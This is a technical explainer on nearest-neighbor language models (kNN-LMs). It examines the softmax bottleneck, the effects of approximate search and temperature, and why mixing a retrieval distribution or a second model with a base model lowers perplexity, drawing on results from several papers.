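Two rows per word are enough to solve the three-word problem. If "left" has a second vector at 1, the same position as the vector for "right", then at $h = 1$ the weights before normalization are $e^{-1} + e^{1} \approx 3.09$ for "left", 1 for "middle" and 2.72 for "right". Both "left" and "right" therefore outweigh "middle", which is impossible with one vector per word.

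Xu and colleagues froze the base model and trained matrices with one to nine vectors per token on the same text. The table shows each matrix's perplexity alone and after mixing with the base model, whose own perplexity was 21.750.

| Vectors per token | Attention-side state, alone | Attention-side state, mixed | Output state, alone | Output state, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.584 | **20.353** | 20.920 | 20.694 |
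| 2 | 21.903 | 20.529 | 20.889 | 20.646 |
| 3 | 22.434 | 20.395 | 20.829 | 20.603 |
| 4 | 21.936 | 20.521 | 20.769 | 20.629 |
| 5 | 22.025 | 20.643 | 20.720 | 20.594 |
| 6 | 21.972 | 20.519 | 20.726 | 20.599 |
| 9 | 22.084 | 20.696 | 20.687 | **20.567** |
| Full datastore (inner product) | infinite | 19.095 | infinite | 21.101 |

With the attention-side state, a single vector per token gives the best mixture with the base model, even though extra vectors improve the matrix's own predictions by up to 0.68 points. With the output state, going from one vector to nine improves the mixture by 0.127 points, about 5% of the kNN-LM's gain. The nine-vector matrix has roughly 300 million trained parameters, more than the base model.

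The last row also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which having more rows is enough. With the output state, a datastore of 150 million rows does worse than a trained matrix of 33,000 rows, so what the rows contain also matters a great deal.

But these results don't rule out a benefit from extra capacity. Xu and colleagues suspected that training leaves a token's vectors close together, so the extra rows would add little flexibility. Two identical vectors for a token only double its weight, which is the same as adding a constant to its score. They suggested that the training objective might need an additional term to push the vectors apart.

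They also tried distributing the vectors unevenly, since common words appear in more varied contexts and some words are harder to predict. Each token received $1 + \log_b f$ vectors, where $f$ was either its frequency or its total training loss. They chose $b$ to keep the average at three vectors per token. With the attention-side state, the mixtures scored 20.387 by frequency, 20.440 by loss and 20.395 with an equal distribution. With the output state, the scores in the same order were 20.572, 20.659 and 20.603.

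These differences are too small to matter. The allocation was also much more even than a datastore's. A token that occurs a thousand times as often as another has a thousand times as many keys in the datastore, but logarithmic allocation gives it only a fixed number of extra vectors.

### Mixture of softmaxes

Yang and colleagues' own remedy was a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden states for each context, turns each into a distribution with the same output matrix, and averages the distributions with weights that also depend on the context:

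$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{c,k}\; \text{softmax}(W h_{c,k})_x$$

Here $K$ is the number of softmaxes, $h_{c,k}$ is the $k$-th hidden state for context $c$, and $\pi_{c,k}$ is its weight. Because the model averages after applying the softmax, the log-probabilities can have a high rank.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers. On Penn Treebank, a small benchmark with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an ordinary model with hidden states of 400 numbers had a measured rank of 400 and a test perplexity of 58.95. Mixtures of different sizes scored as follows:

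| Number of softmaxes | Measured rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Perplexity improves as the rank rises and stops improving once the rank stops rising. Yang and colleagues took this as strong confirmation of their theory. They also reported that the mixture didn't help a model that predicts single characters, where the vocabulary is so small that the bottleneck doesn't arise. On a much larger benchmark of a billion words, the mixture lowered test perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10.

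However, one of their controls complicates the link with rank. It averages the hidden states *before* the softmax, so its rank is limited in the usual way and came out at 280. On Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 57.55, better than that of the mixture of three softmaxes, whose rank was more than twenty times higher. On WikiText-2, a smaller version of WikiText-103, the control did slightly worse than the ordinary model, while the mixture of softmaxes did better. Each additional softmax also adds another predictor to the average, and averaging can lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to rank.

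Xu and colleagues added mixtures of softmaxes to their finished base model and again mixed the result with the model's original predictions. With the attention-side state, their best version used two softmaxes and retrained output vectors, and reached a perplexity of 20.720, worse than the 20.353 from one ordinary trained matrix. The same version without retrained output vectors reached 21.011. With the output state, versions with two to five softmaxes had perplexities from 21.321 to 21.460, at most 0.43 points better than the base model.

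Xu and colleagues expected the mixtures to do worse than the larger matrices because the mixtures add few parameters, only about two million for two softmaxes without retrained output vectors. They also attached the mixtures to a frozen network, whereas Yang and colleagues trained the whole network together with the mixture, so the hidden states could adapt to it. The failure shows that a more flexible output layer can't easily extract the kNN-LM's gain from the existing hidden states. A network trained with such a layer from the beginning might still come closer to that gain.

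### Clustered keys

Compressing the datastore is another way to keep some of its contents in a small matrix. Xu and colleagues grouped the keys into two or three times as many clusters as there are vocabulary tokens, and used each cluster's center as a row of the matrix. Each row stands for several possible next tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in the cluster. They hoped that related meanings would end up together, so that "bank" might share one cluster with "shore" and another with "financial institution". They also allowed the centers to be trained further.

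This didn't work either. Xu and colleagues blamed the information lost in clustering and the uneven spread of tokens across the clusters, but gave no perplexities. Each center replaced 1,500 to 2,300 keys on average, whereas the earlier work they cite had only halved a datastore by clustering, without losing performance. The keys may therefore still be moderately redundant, even though a few tens of thousands of centers could not replace them.

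### Words that can never be ranked first

The three-word model also can never make "middle" the single most likely word, because "middle" always scores 0 and at least one of the other two words always scores 0 or more. In more dimensions, the same is true of any word whose output vector lies inside the region enclosed by the other words' vectors (their convex hull), because for every hidden state some other word scores at least as high.

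If a base model can never rank some words first, a datastore would solve the problem, since any word can come first when the query is close enough to one of that word's keys. But Xu and colleagues examined the output vectors of their own base model and of Khandelwal and colleagues' model, and found that every word in both vocabularies can be ranked first. The problem sometimes occurs in small recurrent networks but is rare in transformers. It can't explain the gain of a kNN-LM whose base model doesn't have it.

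The result does not rule out a softmax bottleneck, because an output layer that can rank any word first may still be unable to give two particular words the right probabilities at the same time.

### Searching for a hidden state that matches the kNN-LM

All these experiments tried to improve on the base model's output layer. Chiang and colleagues asked whether the original layer was already good enough. If the softmax bottleneck explains why the kNN-LM outperforms the base model, no hidden state should make the output layer produce the kNN-LM's predictions.

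Their search for substitute vectors, which used a base model trained on WikiText-103, therefore included the output state. For each test context, they looked for the vector $z$ from which the output layer would best reproduce the kNN-LM's distribution:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\; \text{KL}\big[f(z)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{kNN-LM}}\big]$$

Here $f$ is the trained output layer with its softmax, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The search changes only $z$. The output matrix is the same for every context, so the rank limit still applies. Chiang and colleagues used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and stopped when a step changed the divergence by less than 0.001.

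The resulting distributions had a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for the kNN-LM and 20.13 for the base model. Their average divergence from the kNN-LM was 0.07. The output layer can therefore make predictions as good as the kNN-LM's, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that the softmax bottleneck does not cause the gap between the base model and the kNN-LM.

The perplexity supports this conclusion better than the divergence does. Written out, the divergence is

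$$\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $q$ is the output layer's distribution and $p$ is the kNN-LM's. Each token's term is weighted by $q$, so a token to which the output layer gives almost no probability hardly counts, even if the kNN-LM gives it much more. Suppose the output layer copied the kNN-LM's distribution but removed a group of unlikely words that together hold 6.8% of the probability, sharing it out among the rest. The divergence would be only 0.07.

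The base model's distribution is also fairly close to the kNN-LM's by this measure. At the usual $\lambda$ of 0.25, mixing in the neighbors lowers a token's log-probability by at most 0.29 nats, so the divergence between the two can't exceed 0.29. A value of 0.07 is clearly better than that maximum, but not negligible.

Perplexity doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the probability of the word that actually came next. If the substitute vectors had removed many unlikely words that did occur, perplexity would have risen sharply. Instead it was slightly lower than the kNN-LM's 16.92, so the match is imperfect, but the differences happened to help a little. Individual unlikely words may still have badly wrong probabilities, but on average such errors can't be raising perplexity much.

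### Finding the vector through the last feed-forward layer

When the search instead adjusted the vector entering the last feed-forward layer, the match was almost as close, with an average divergence of 0.10.

That result required the large learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 or less and only 100 steps, the search through this layer hardly improved on the base model. Another run with the small learning rate appears to have used the correct next word as its target instead of the kNN-LM's distribution, but it lowered perplexity only to 19.41. A search with the correct word as its target should be able to bring perplexity close to 1, so the vector can't have moved far enough to have much effect.

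The optimizer explains part of this. For the original search, Chiang and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent in which the learning rate roughly sets how far each number moves per step. If they used it again here, 100 steps at 0.001 would change each number by at most about 0.1. That was enough when the vector went directly into the output matrix, but far too little when it went through the feed-forward layer first. None of this explains why the base model's earlier layers don't produce suitable vectors.

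### Whether the bottleneck limits current models

Later theoretical work helps explain why the search succeeded. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) derives bounds on how many of the most likely tokens in a distribution an output layer can assign accurate probabilities to at once. Even a random output matrix can do this for a fairly large number of top tokens, and experiments with random and trained matrices supported this result. Basri and Jacobs therefore doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

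Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the single most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. If the words' output vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each word scores highest when the hidden state points in the same direction as its vector. Lengthening the hidden state then raises that word's probability from an equal share toward 1. The three-word model failed only because its vectors all lay on one line.

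A kNN-LM makes the kind of change that these results permit. The neighbor distribution usually gives non-zero probability to only a few tokens, so mixing it in raises the probabilities of those tokens and scales all the others down by the same factor. A 1,024-dimensional space has more than enough dimensions for an output layer to raise a few chosen tokens.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested Yang and colleagues' hypothesis about language more directly. He took about 84,000 word sequences from the Pile, a large text collection, and counted which tokens followed each one anywhere in the collection. He then freely chose an output matrix, and a vector of 2,560 numbers for each sequence, to fit these distributions as closely as possible. The hidden states in one of the Pythia models also have 2,560 numbers. The Pythia models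 were trained on the Pile and have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters.

The fit was very good, and much closer to the counts than any Pythia model was at the end of training. So the low rank of the output layer doesn't explain why the models fail to match their training data on these sequences. Izzo's result agrees with Chiang and colleagues', although he used sequences from the training text and let the output matrix change, while they used new text and kept the matrix fixed.

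The main weakness of the comparison, which Izzo acknowledges, is that his output matrix only had to work for 84,000 contexts, while a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training. He argues that this is less unfair than it sounds, because the chosen sequences occur about 254 billion times in total. Still, a larger and more varied set of contexts could have a higher rank, and it is unknown whether the matrix would still fit well.

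*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still supports the original view, stating that researchers have shown that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice. It cites Basri and Jacobs among the evidence, although their own conclusion supports the opposite view. The disagreement may be partly about which tokens matter. The rank limit must cause errors if language has a high enough rank, but the theoretical results suggest that those errors can fall mostly on unlikely tokens.

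### The bottleneck as a training problem

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer harms the model during training. For each prediction, the training procedure computes a correction with one number per vocabulary token. The correction raises the correct token's score and lowers the others in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The procedure then multiplies the correction by the output matrix, compressing it to the size of the hidden state, and passes the result to the earlier layers. Any part of the correction that the matrix maps to zero never reaches those layers.

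Godey and Artzi measured the lost part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models and found that it has 95% to 99% of the correction's length. The surviving part still has 31% of the correction's length when the lost part has 95%, and 14% when the lost part has 99%, because the two parts are at right angles and the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the full length. This fits the cosine similarity they measured between the surviving part and the full correction, which was mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

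They then trained eight models with about two billion parameters each. All eight had the same transformer layers, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but the output layer first projected the hidden state to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. Models with wider output layers learned faster throughout. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, and even the step from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions brought a small improvement.

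This experiment can't separate the two effects, because a narrower output layer also limits which distributions the model can express. So Godey and Artzi invented a language that is trivial to express, in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. A model with hidden states of 576 numbers learned it easily when there were 1,024 symbols. Learning became harder as the number of symbols grew, and with 131,072 symbols no learning rate they tried worked properly. But some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol. The training text stayed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest language and about 300 times in the largest.

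The measured gradient loss is also open to interpretation, because the compressed correction is still the exact gradient for the hidden state. Compression removes a change in the scores that no adjustment of the hidden state could have produced. Godey and Artzi show that changing the scores directly would reduce the training loss far more efficiently, but a model with an ordinary output layer can't do that.

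Godey and Artzi's account, if correct, could help explain why the base model's earlier layers miss the hidden states that Chiang and colleagues found. It would also fit the failure of mixtures of softmaxes, because the gradient still has to pass through a hidden state of the same size, however flexible the output layer is. A datastore avoids this problem because it records each next token directly and needs no gradient. Godey and Artzi didn't test kNN-LMs, but adding a same-text datastore to each of their eight models would help test this explanation. If the datastore makes up for poor training signals, its benefit should shrink as the output layer gets wider.

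## Approximate search and temperature

The neighbor term has more rows than an ordinary output layer, but it uses only 1,024 of them for each prediction. FAISS, the search library, doesn't always find the 1,024 nearest keys, and it estimates distances from compressed copies of the keys. Xu and colleagues found that these errors lowered perplexity, and they suggested that the errors prevent overfitting. But their temperature experiments show that much of the apparent benefit came from the scale of the distances.

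### How FAISS finds neighbors

FAISS clusters the keys to save time and compresses them to save memory. It builds the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places a set of centers among the keys and assigns each key to the nearest center (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, *The Faiss Library*, 2024). At search time, FAISS compares the query with the centers and looks only at the keys in the closest few clusters.

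Khandelwal and colleagues used 4,096 clusters, whose centers they learned from a random sample of one million keys, and searched 32 clusters per query. With 103 million keys, the average cluster has about 25,000. If all clusters were the same size, a search would need

$$4{,}096 + 32 \times \frac{103{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 809{,}000$$

distance calculations, less than 1% of the number for an exact search.

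The compression method, product quantization, cuts a vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match from a short learned list. FAISS then only has to store each match's position in its list, which takes one byte if the list has 256 entries. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key to 64 bytes, enough for 64 pieces of 16 numbers each. The same key takes 2,048 bytes at 16-bit precision, so compression shrinks the WikiText-103 keys from about 211 gigabytes to under 7.

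These shortcuts cause two kinds of error:

- **Wrong neighbors.** A close key may be in a cluster that FAISS doesn't search, or compression may distort its distance enough to push it out of the top 1,024. A more distant key then takes its place.
- **Wrong distances.** Even when FAISS finds the right key, it measures the distance from the query to the compressed copy. This changes the key's weight in the neighbor distribution.

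A system can correct the distances after the search by reading the retrieved neighbors' original keys, but this is slow. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports a speed of 277 tokens per second with the compressed distances and less than one token per second when reading the original keys from disk. The base model alone processed 3,847 tokens per second.

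### What temperature does

Suppose a search returns three neighbors with squared distances of 10, 11 and 13. The word "Paris" followed the closest one, and "London" followed the other two. Dividing the distances by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | "Paris" | "London" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| very high | 0.33 | 0.67 |

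At low temperatures, the prediction copies the closest neighbor's next word. At very high temperatures, it ignores distance and counts how many neighbors are followed by each word. The best temperature depends on how well small differences in distance predict the next word and on the scale of the vectors.

Compression can also flatten the distribution. Suppose two keys are single numbers, 10 and 14, and FAISS replaces both with their average, 12. For a query at 10, the true squared distances are 0 and 16, so the first key should have almost nine million times the weight of the second. After compression, both squared distances are 4 and the weights are equal. For a query further away, at 20, the true squared distances are 100 and 36, which average 68, while the compressed distance is 64. So compression makes very close keys look further away and distant keys look, on average, slightly closer.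 Comparing compressed and true distances at a fixed temperature therefore mixes the effect of accuracy with an effect much like changing the temperature.

### Search errors that lower perplexity

Xu and colleagues corrected the two kinds of error one at a time. They found the true nearest neighbors by splitting the datastore into smaller parts, searching each part exhaustively and combining the results. They kept the temperature at 1 throughout and tuned $\lambda$ for each version.

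| Neighbors | Distances | Best $\lambda$ | Perplexity of the mixture | Oracle perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | approximate | 0.271 | **19.174** | 14.230 |
| Approximate | true | 0.176 | 19.672 | 14.393 |
| True | true | 0.172 | 19.735 | 14.480 |

Each correction made the mixture worse. The full difference is 0.561 points, or 2.6% of the base model's perplexity. This matches the 2.6% improvement that Xu and colleagues attribute to approximate search in their introduction.

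Almost all of the difference comes from the distances. Replacing the approximate distances with true ones raises perplexity by 0.498 points, and then replacing the approximate neighbors with the true ones adds only 0.063. The interpolation weight $\lambda$ falls from 0.271 to 0.176 with the first change and barely moves with the second. This drop is consistent with true distances making the neighbor distribution too confident. A lower $\lambda$ limits the damage from confident mistakes but also reduces the benefit of correct predictions. A higher temperature could instead spread the probability over more neighbors.

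### The regularization hypothesis

Xu and colleagues proposed that approximate search acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They treated the neighbor term as a separate model with the datastore as its training data. They reasoned that exact search might overfit this text, since the base model had learned from it too, and that approximate search might prevent this. They pointed to a similar effect in machine translation, where an approximate search for the highest-scoring sentence often gives better translations than an exact search, because the translation model's scores are imperfect and its highest-scoring output is sometimes an empty sentence.

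Overfitting here probably means that predictions depend too heavily on a few stored passages, since nobody trains the neighbor term and the test passages are not in the datastore. If the closest neighbor has nearly all the weight, its accidental features determine the prediction. Giving other neighbors more weight would make the prediction more stable, but this doesn't require search errors, because raising the temperature has the same effect.

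To find out which words benefit, Xu and colleagues compared approximate with true neighbors, using true distances for both. For each word that occurred at least ten times in the evaluation text, they counted how often the neighbor distribution gave it a higher probability than the base model did. Approximate neighbors did relatively better on longer words, and on words that occur next to many different words. They measured this variety by entropy, which for the following word is

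$$H_{\text{forward}}(w) = -\sum_{w'} p(w' \mid w)\log p(w' \mid w)$$

where $p(w' \mid w)$ is the probability that $w'$ comes right after $w$. The entropy is zero if the same word always follows and rises as the possibilities become more numerous and more even. A second measure did the same for the preceding word. "Francisco" has a low entropy by this measure because it mostly comes after "San", and words like it did better with exact search.

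Xu and colleagues took both trends as support for regularization, suggesting that long words and words with varied contexts are more prone to overfitting. The evidence is fairly weak. They thought longer words did better partly because many are proper nouns, but "Francisco" is also a long proper noun. The counts also show only how often the neighbor distribution beats the base model, not by how much. Overall, the two searches differ by just 0.063 points at temperature 1. Whether compression causes larger errors for rare words than for common ones is a separate question.

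### What remains after tuning the temperature

Xu and colleagues then varied the temperature from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, using both the full datastore and a random 5% of it. A temperature of 1 was close to the best for both sizes with approximate neighbors and approximate distances, but not with true distances. The table above therefore compares one version near its best temperature with two that are not near theirs.

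Tuning changes the result for distances but not for neighbors. Xu and colleagues plotted the tuned perplexities but didn't list their values, so the last two columns below give only the direction.

| Change | Full datastore, temperature 1 | Full datastore, tuned | 5% datastore, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distances replace approximate ones | 0.498 points worse | better | worse |
| True neighbors replace approximate ones | 0.063 points worse | somewhat worse | somewhat worse |

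With the full datastore, the best version combines approximate neighbors with true distances and uses a tuned temperature. At temperature 1, this combination has a perplexity of 19.672, and another version reaches 19.174. The tuned combination beats that other version, so tuning must lower its perplexity by about half a point or more. Xu and colleagues report that the gap between the default and the best temperature can reach 3.7% in some settings, more than the 2.6% they attribute to approximate search.

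The supposed benefit of using approximate distances with the full datastore therefore came from their scale. A small benefit from approximate neighbors remains, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the improvement comes mainly from the neighbors rather than the distances. That conclusion is reasonable given the tuned results, but it doesn't fit the 2.6% figure, because the neighbors account for only about a ninth of it.

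The results for the 5% datastore fit the regularization hypothesis better, because approximate distances still help after tuning. Xu and colleagues explained that a small datastore is a small training set, so it needs more regularization. However, they also treated the datastore's size as the capacity of the neighbor model, and a model with less capacity usually needs less regularization, so they could have used their analogy to explain either result. Alternatively, exact distances may be less informative in a small datastore, where the nearest passages are less similar to the query. Adding random noise to the true distances, and tuning the temperature each time, would test more directly whether errors themselves help.

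### The opposite result in the original system

Khandelwal and colleagues had already compared approximate and true distances and found the opposite. Recalculating the distances with full-precision keys improved validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. On the test text, He and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.65 for the same system with approximate distances, compared with 16.12 for the original version with recalculated ones. True distances therefore helped that system about as much as they hurt the one Xu and colleagues built.

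Nobody tuned the temperature for either system in these comparisons, and they used different base models. If their keys had different typical distances, a temperature of 1 could easily have been too low for true distances in one system and about right in the other.

The original comparison may also have changed both the precision of the distances and whether they were squared. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the approximate distances as not squared and the full-precision ones as squared. Squaring doesn't change which neighbor is closest, but it greatly changes the weights. If the exponential uses squared distances of 100 and 109, the two neighbors' weights differ by a factor of about 8,100. If it uses the unsquared distances, 10 and 10.44, the factor is about 1.6. If the description is accurate, the gain of 0.44 points might come partly or entirely from squaring.

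Xu and colleagues say that a temperature of 1 was close to optimal in the original settings only by coincidence. Their evidence comes from approximate distances, but Khandelwal and colleagues used recalculated distances for their main WikiText-103 result. Errors in the distances therefore can't explain the gain in the original system, though the search still returned some wrong neighbors.

### Keys with fewer dimensions

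To make kNN-LMs faster, He and colleagues shortened the keys with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and discards the others. Cutting the WikiText-103 keys from 1,024 to 512 numbers made prediction 3.6 times as fast and also lowered perplexity slightly, from 16.46 to 16.25 on the validation text and from 16.65 to 16.40 on the test text. Xu and colleagues suggested that PCA helps in the same way as approximate search, by adding another source of approximation.

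PCA may instead have made the distances more accurate. FAISS still compressed the shortened keys, and if the compressed size stayed at 64 bytes, each byte had to represent 8 numbers instead of 16. Douze and colleagues note that applying PCA to large vectors before compression is often beneficial, because k-means is more likely to settle on a poor solution in many dimensions. According to He and colleagues, the FAISS version of PCA also rotates the shortened vectors at random, which evens out the variation between dimensions and may further help compression. More accurate compression could outweigh the loss from the discarded directions.

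The perplexities are at least consistent with this. Using approximate distances instead of recalculated ones raised test perplexity by 0.53 points, and PCA reversed 0.25 points of that increase. If extra approximation helped in itself, it would be odd for the shortened keys to do better than the compressed originals but worse than the uncompressed ones. But PCA also shrinks the distances, so temperature could again be part of the explanation.

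PCA also helped when the datastore held text the base model had never seen. He et al. gave a model trained on news a datastore of 19 million tokens of legal text, and shortening the keys from 1,536 numbers to 512 lowered perplexity from 12.64 to 11.59. Overfitting to text that both predictors had seen therefore can't explain this improvement.

Larger approximations clearly hurt performance. With fewer than 256 dimensions, perplexity on WikiText-103 rose sharply, and with fewer than 128 the kNN-LM lost its advantage over the base model. He and colleagues also tried averaging groups of keys that shared a next word, which cut the datastore to one fifth of its original size. The mixture then did worse than the base model alone, and they suspected that large errors in the distances were the cause. Deleting keys at random worked better than averaging them.

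### How much of the gain depends on approximation

Even without temperature tuning, Xu and colleagues' system kept 78% of its gain when exact search replaced approximate search. Approximation can account for at most the remaining 22%, and most of this came from distances that were better scaled for a temperature of 1. Wrong neighbors accounted for 2.4% of the gain at that temperature. Their share could be larger after tuning, but Xu and colleagues describe it only as a modest difference.

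Finding the exact nearest neighbors may matter less than expected because the system uses so many. Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity kept improving as they raised the number of neighbors to 1,024, although eight were enough to beat the best earlier result on WikiText-103. If approximate search replaces some of the nearest passages with slightly more distant ones, plenty of useful examples remain. However, the retrieved passages are then not always the most similar ones in the datastore, which complicates using them as an explanation.

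Temperature affects how much a kNN-LM improves on its base model, but it can't be the source of the improvement, since it only redistributes probability among words that the search has already found. Xu and colleagues tried keeping only the base model's most likely words, adjusting the temperature, and mixing the result with the original predictions. This brought no improvement, so a sharper or flatter copy of the base model's predictions is not enough to produce the kNN-LM's gain.

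## The effect of averaging two predictors

Averaging the neighbor distribution with the base model can lower perplexity even though the neighbor distribution's perplexity is infinite. A token the neighbors miss loses only a fixed fraction of its base-model probability, while the probability of a token they predict well can rise many times over. Xu and colleagues found that averaging in a second language model, with no retrieval, improved their base model slightly more than the datastore did. But adding the datastore to an average of several language models still helped, so averaging doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

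### Limited losses and unlimited gains

For any one token, the effect of mixing depends on $\lambda$ and on the ratio $r$ between the two probabilities of the word that actually comes next. Dividing the mixture formula by $p_{LM}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{p_{LM}} = \ln(1-\lambda+\lambda r), \qquad r = \frac{p_{kNN}}{p_{LM}}$$

When $r$ is 1, the word's probability doesn't change. It rises whenever $r$ is greater than 1, whatever the value of $\lambda$, as *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out. The word's log probability falls most when the search misses the word completely, which makes $r$ 0. The drop is then $-\ln(1-\lambda)$, the 0.29 nats calculated earlier for $\lambda = 0.25$. The gain has no fixed limit, because $r$ can be very large when the base model gives the right word a tiny probability.

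The table applies the formula to the "development" example and four others from Khandelwal and colleagues, with $\lambda = 0.25$. The last column is each gain divided by 0.29 nats, the loss added by a complete miss.

| Next word | Base model | Neighbors | Mixture | Gain in nats | Complete misses offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour | 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.268 | 2.37 | 8.2 |
| development | 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.343 | 1.02 | 3.5 |
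| develops | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.62 | 2.2 |
| Carmen | 0.167 | 0.624 | 0.281 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| 1998 | 0.503 | 0.959 | 0.617 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

Khandelwal and colleagues picked cases in which the neighbors did better, so these tokens aren't typical. But they show how much the base model's probability matters. The probability of "develops" rises only from 0.7% to 1.3%, yet its log-loss improves more than that of "Carmen", because the improvement depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old. "1998" gains little because the base model already gave it about even odds.

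The asymmetry reverses for words that the base model predicts confidently. If it gives the right word a probability above 3/7 (about 0.43), even a perfect neighbor distribution gains less than a complete miss loses. At a probability of 0.95, a perfect hit gains 0.013 nats, so it takes 22 hits to offset one miss. Mixing therefore helps mainly on words that the base model predicts poorly.

The limit on losses is an instance of a general result. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a short proof that a Bayesian mixture's log-loss on a whole text exceeds that of any component by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the component's initial weight. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the text because a Bayesian mixture shifts its weights toward the components that have predicted best so far. A kNN-LM uses the same weights at every token. *Universal Codes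 from Switching Strategies* (2013) calls this an elementwise mixture and derives a bound that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The Bayesian bound is much tighter, but a Bayesian mixture would be useless here because the neighbors' weight would drop permanently to zero the first time they missed the right word. A fixed weight allows a larger loss in the worst case, but the neighbors can still contribute after a miss.

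### When a second predictor helps on average

Since $\ln(1+x)$ is never greater than $x$, the average gain from mixing satisfies

$$\text{average gain} \le \lambda\,(\bar r - 1)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r$ over all tokens. If $\bar r$ is 1 or less, no value of $\lambda$ can improve the base model. If it is greater than 1, a small enough $\lambda$ always does, because the two sides are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is close to zero.

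This is why neighbors with infinite perplexity can still improve the mixture. A single complete miss makes the neighbor distribution's own log-loss infinite, but it only adds a zero to the average $\bar r$. Suppose the neighbors miss 80% of the words completely and have a ratio of 8 on the rest, roughly as for "development". Then $\bar r$ is 1.6, so some amount of mixing helps. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.09, which lowers the loss by 0.022 nats per token. A $\lambda$ of 0.25 would raise the loss by 0.028 nats, because the added loss on the missed words would outweigh the gain on the rest. The neighbors in a real kNN-LM do better than this, though they still lower the probability of most words.

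The condition also shows what averaging can't do. If the base model's probabilities were exactly right, each possible next word $y$ would occur with probability $p_{LM}(y)$, and the expected ratio would be

$$\sum_y p_{LM}(y)\,\frac{p_{kNN}(y)}{p_{LM}(y)} = \sum_y p_{kNN}(y) = 1$$

No second predictor could improve a model whose probabilities were already correct. So whenever mixing helps, the base model's probabilities are wrong in a way that the second predictor partly corrects. That could be because the second predictor has information that the base model lacks, or only because the two make different random errors.

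Poor predictors were useful in mixtures long before kNN-LMs. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) describes a mixture of several language models with weights tuned on held-out text. One of the simpler word-counting models received a relatively high weight despite its poor perplexity, while a stronger baseline of the same type received a fairly small one.

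### A second language model in place of the datastore

To see how much averaging can lower perplexity without retrieval, Xu and colleagues trained another model with the same architecture as their base model but a different random seed. They also trained versions with two or three output vectors per vocabulary token. The base model's perplexity was 21.750.

| Second predictor | Alone | Mixed with base model |
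|---|---|---|
| Datastore (squared distance) | infinite | 19.174 |
| Second model, one vector per token | 21.569 | **18.941** |
| Second model, two vectors per token | 21.914 | 18.948 |
| Second model, three vectors per token | 22.206 | 18.981 |

The best of these mixtures improves on the base model by 2.809 points, compared with 2.576 for the datastore. The second model was trained on the same text and by itself is hardly better than the first, so nearly all of the improvement must come from differences between the two training runs. Alone, the three-vector model is 0.64 points worse than the one-vector model, but its mixture is only 0.04 points worse.

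*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard way to describe such an improvement. The log-loss of an averaged prediction equals the average log-loss of its members minus a term called the Jensen gap. The gap is zero when the members make identical predictions and grows as they disagree more. For Xu and colleagues' two language models, it is about 0.13 nats. The formula doesn't help with a kNN-LM, because the members' average loss and the gap are both infinite.

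Differences between random seeds seem to matter a lot when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text several times. Averaging three of them gave a lower loss than the 3.43 nats they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. They explain this with an earlier theory that data often contain several clues to the right answer, but a single training run tends to learn only one, and separate runs happen to learn different ones.

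Xu and colleagues' base model had a similar ratio of parameters to training tokens, with 268 million parameters and about 150 million tokens, so it is not surprising that adding a second model helped a lot. The gain from a datastore built from the same training text may be large for a related reason, if the stored passages contain information that the model failed to learn in one training run.

Kim and colleagues averaged logits, the scores that go into the softmax, which amounts to multiplying the models' probabilities and rescaling. This would not work for a kNN-LM, because any word with zero probability under the neighbor distribution would also have zero probability in the combination. The limit on losses applies only when the system averages the probabilities themselves.

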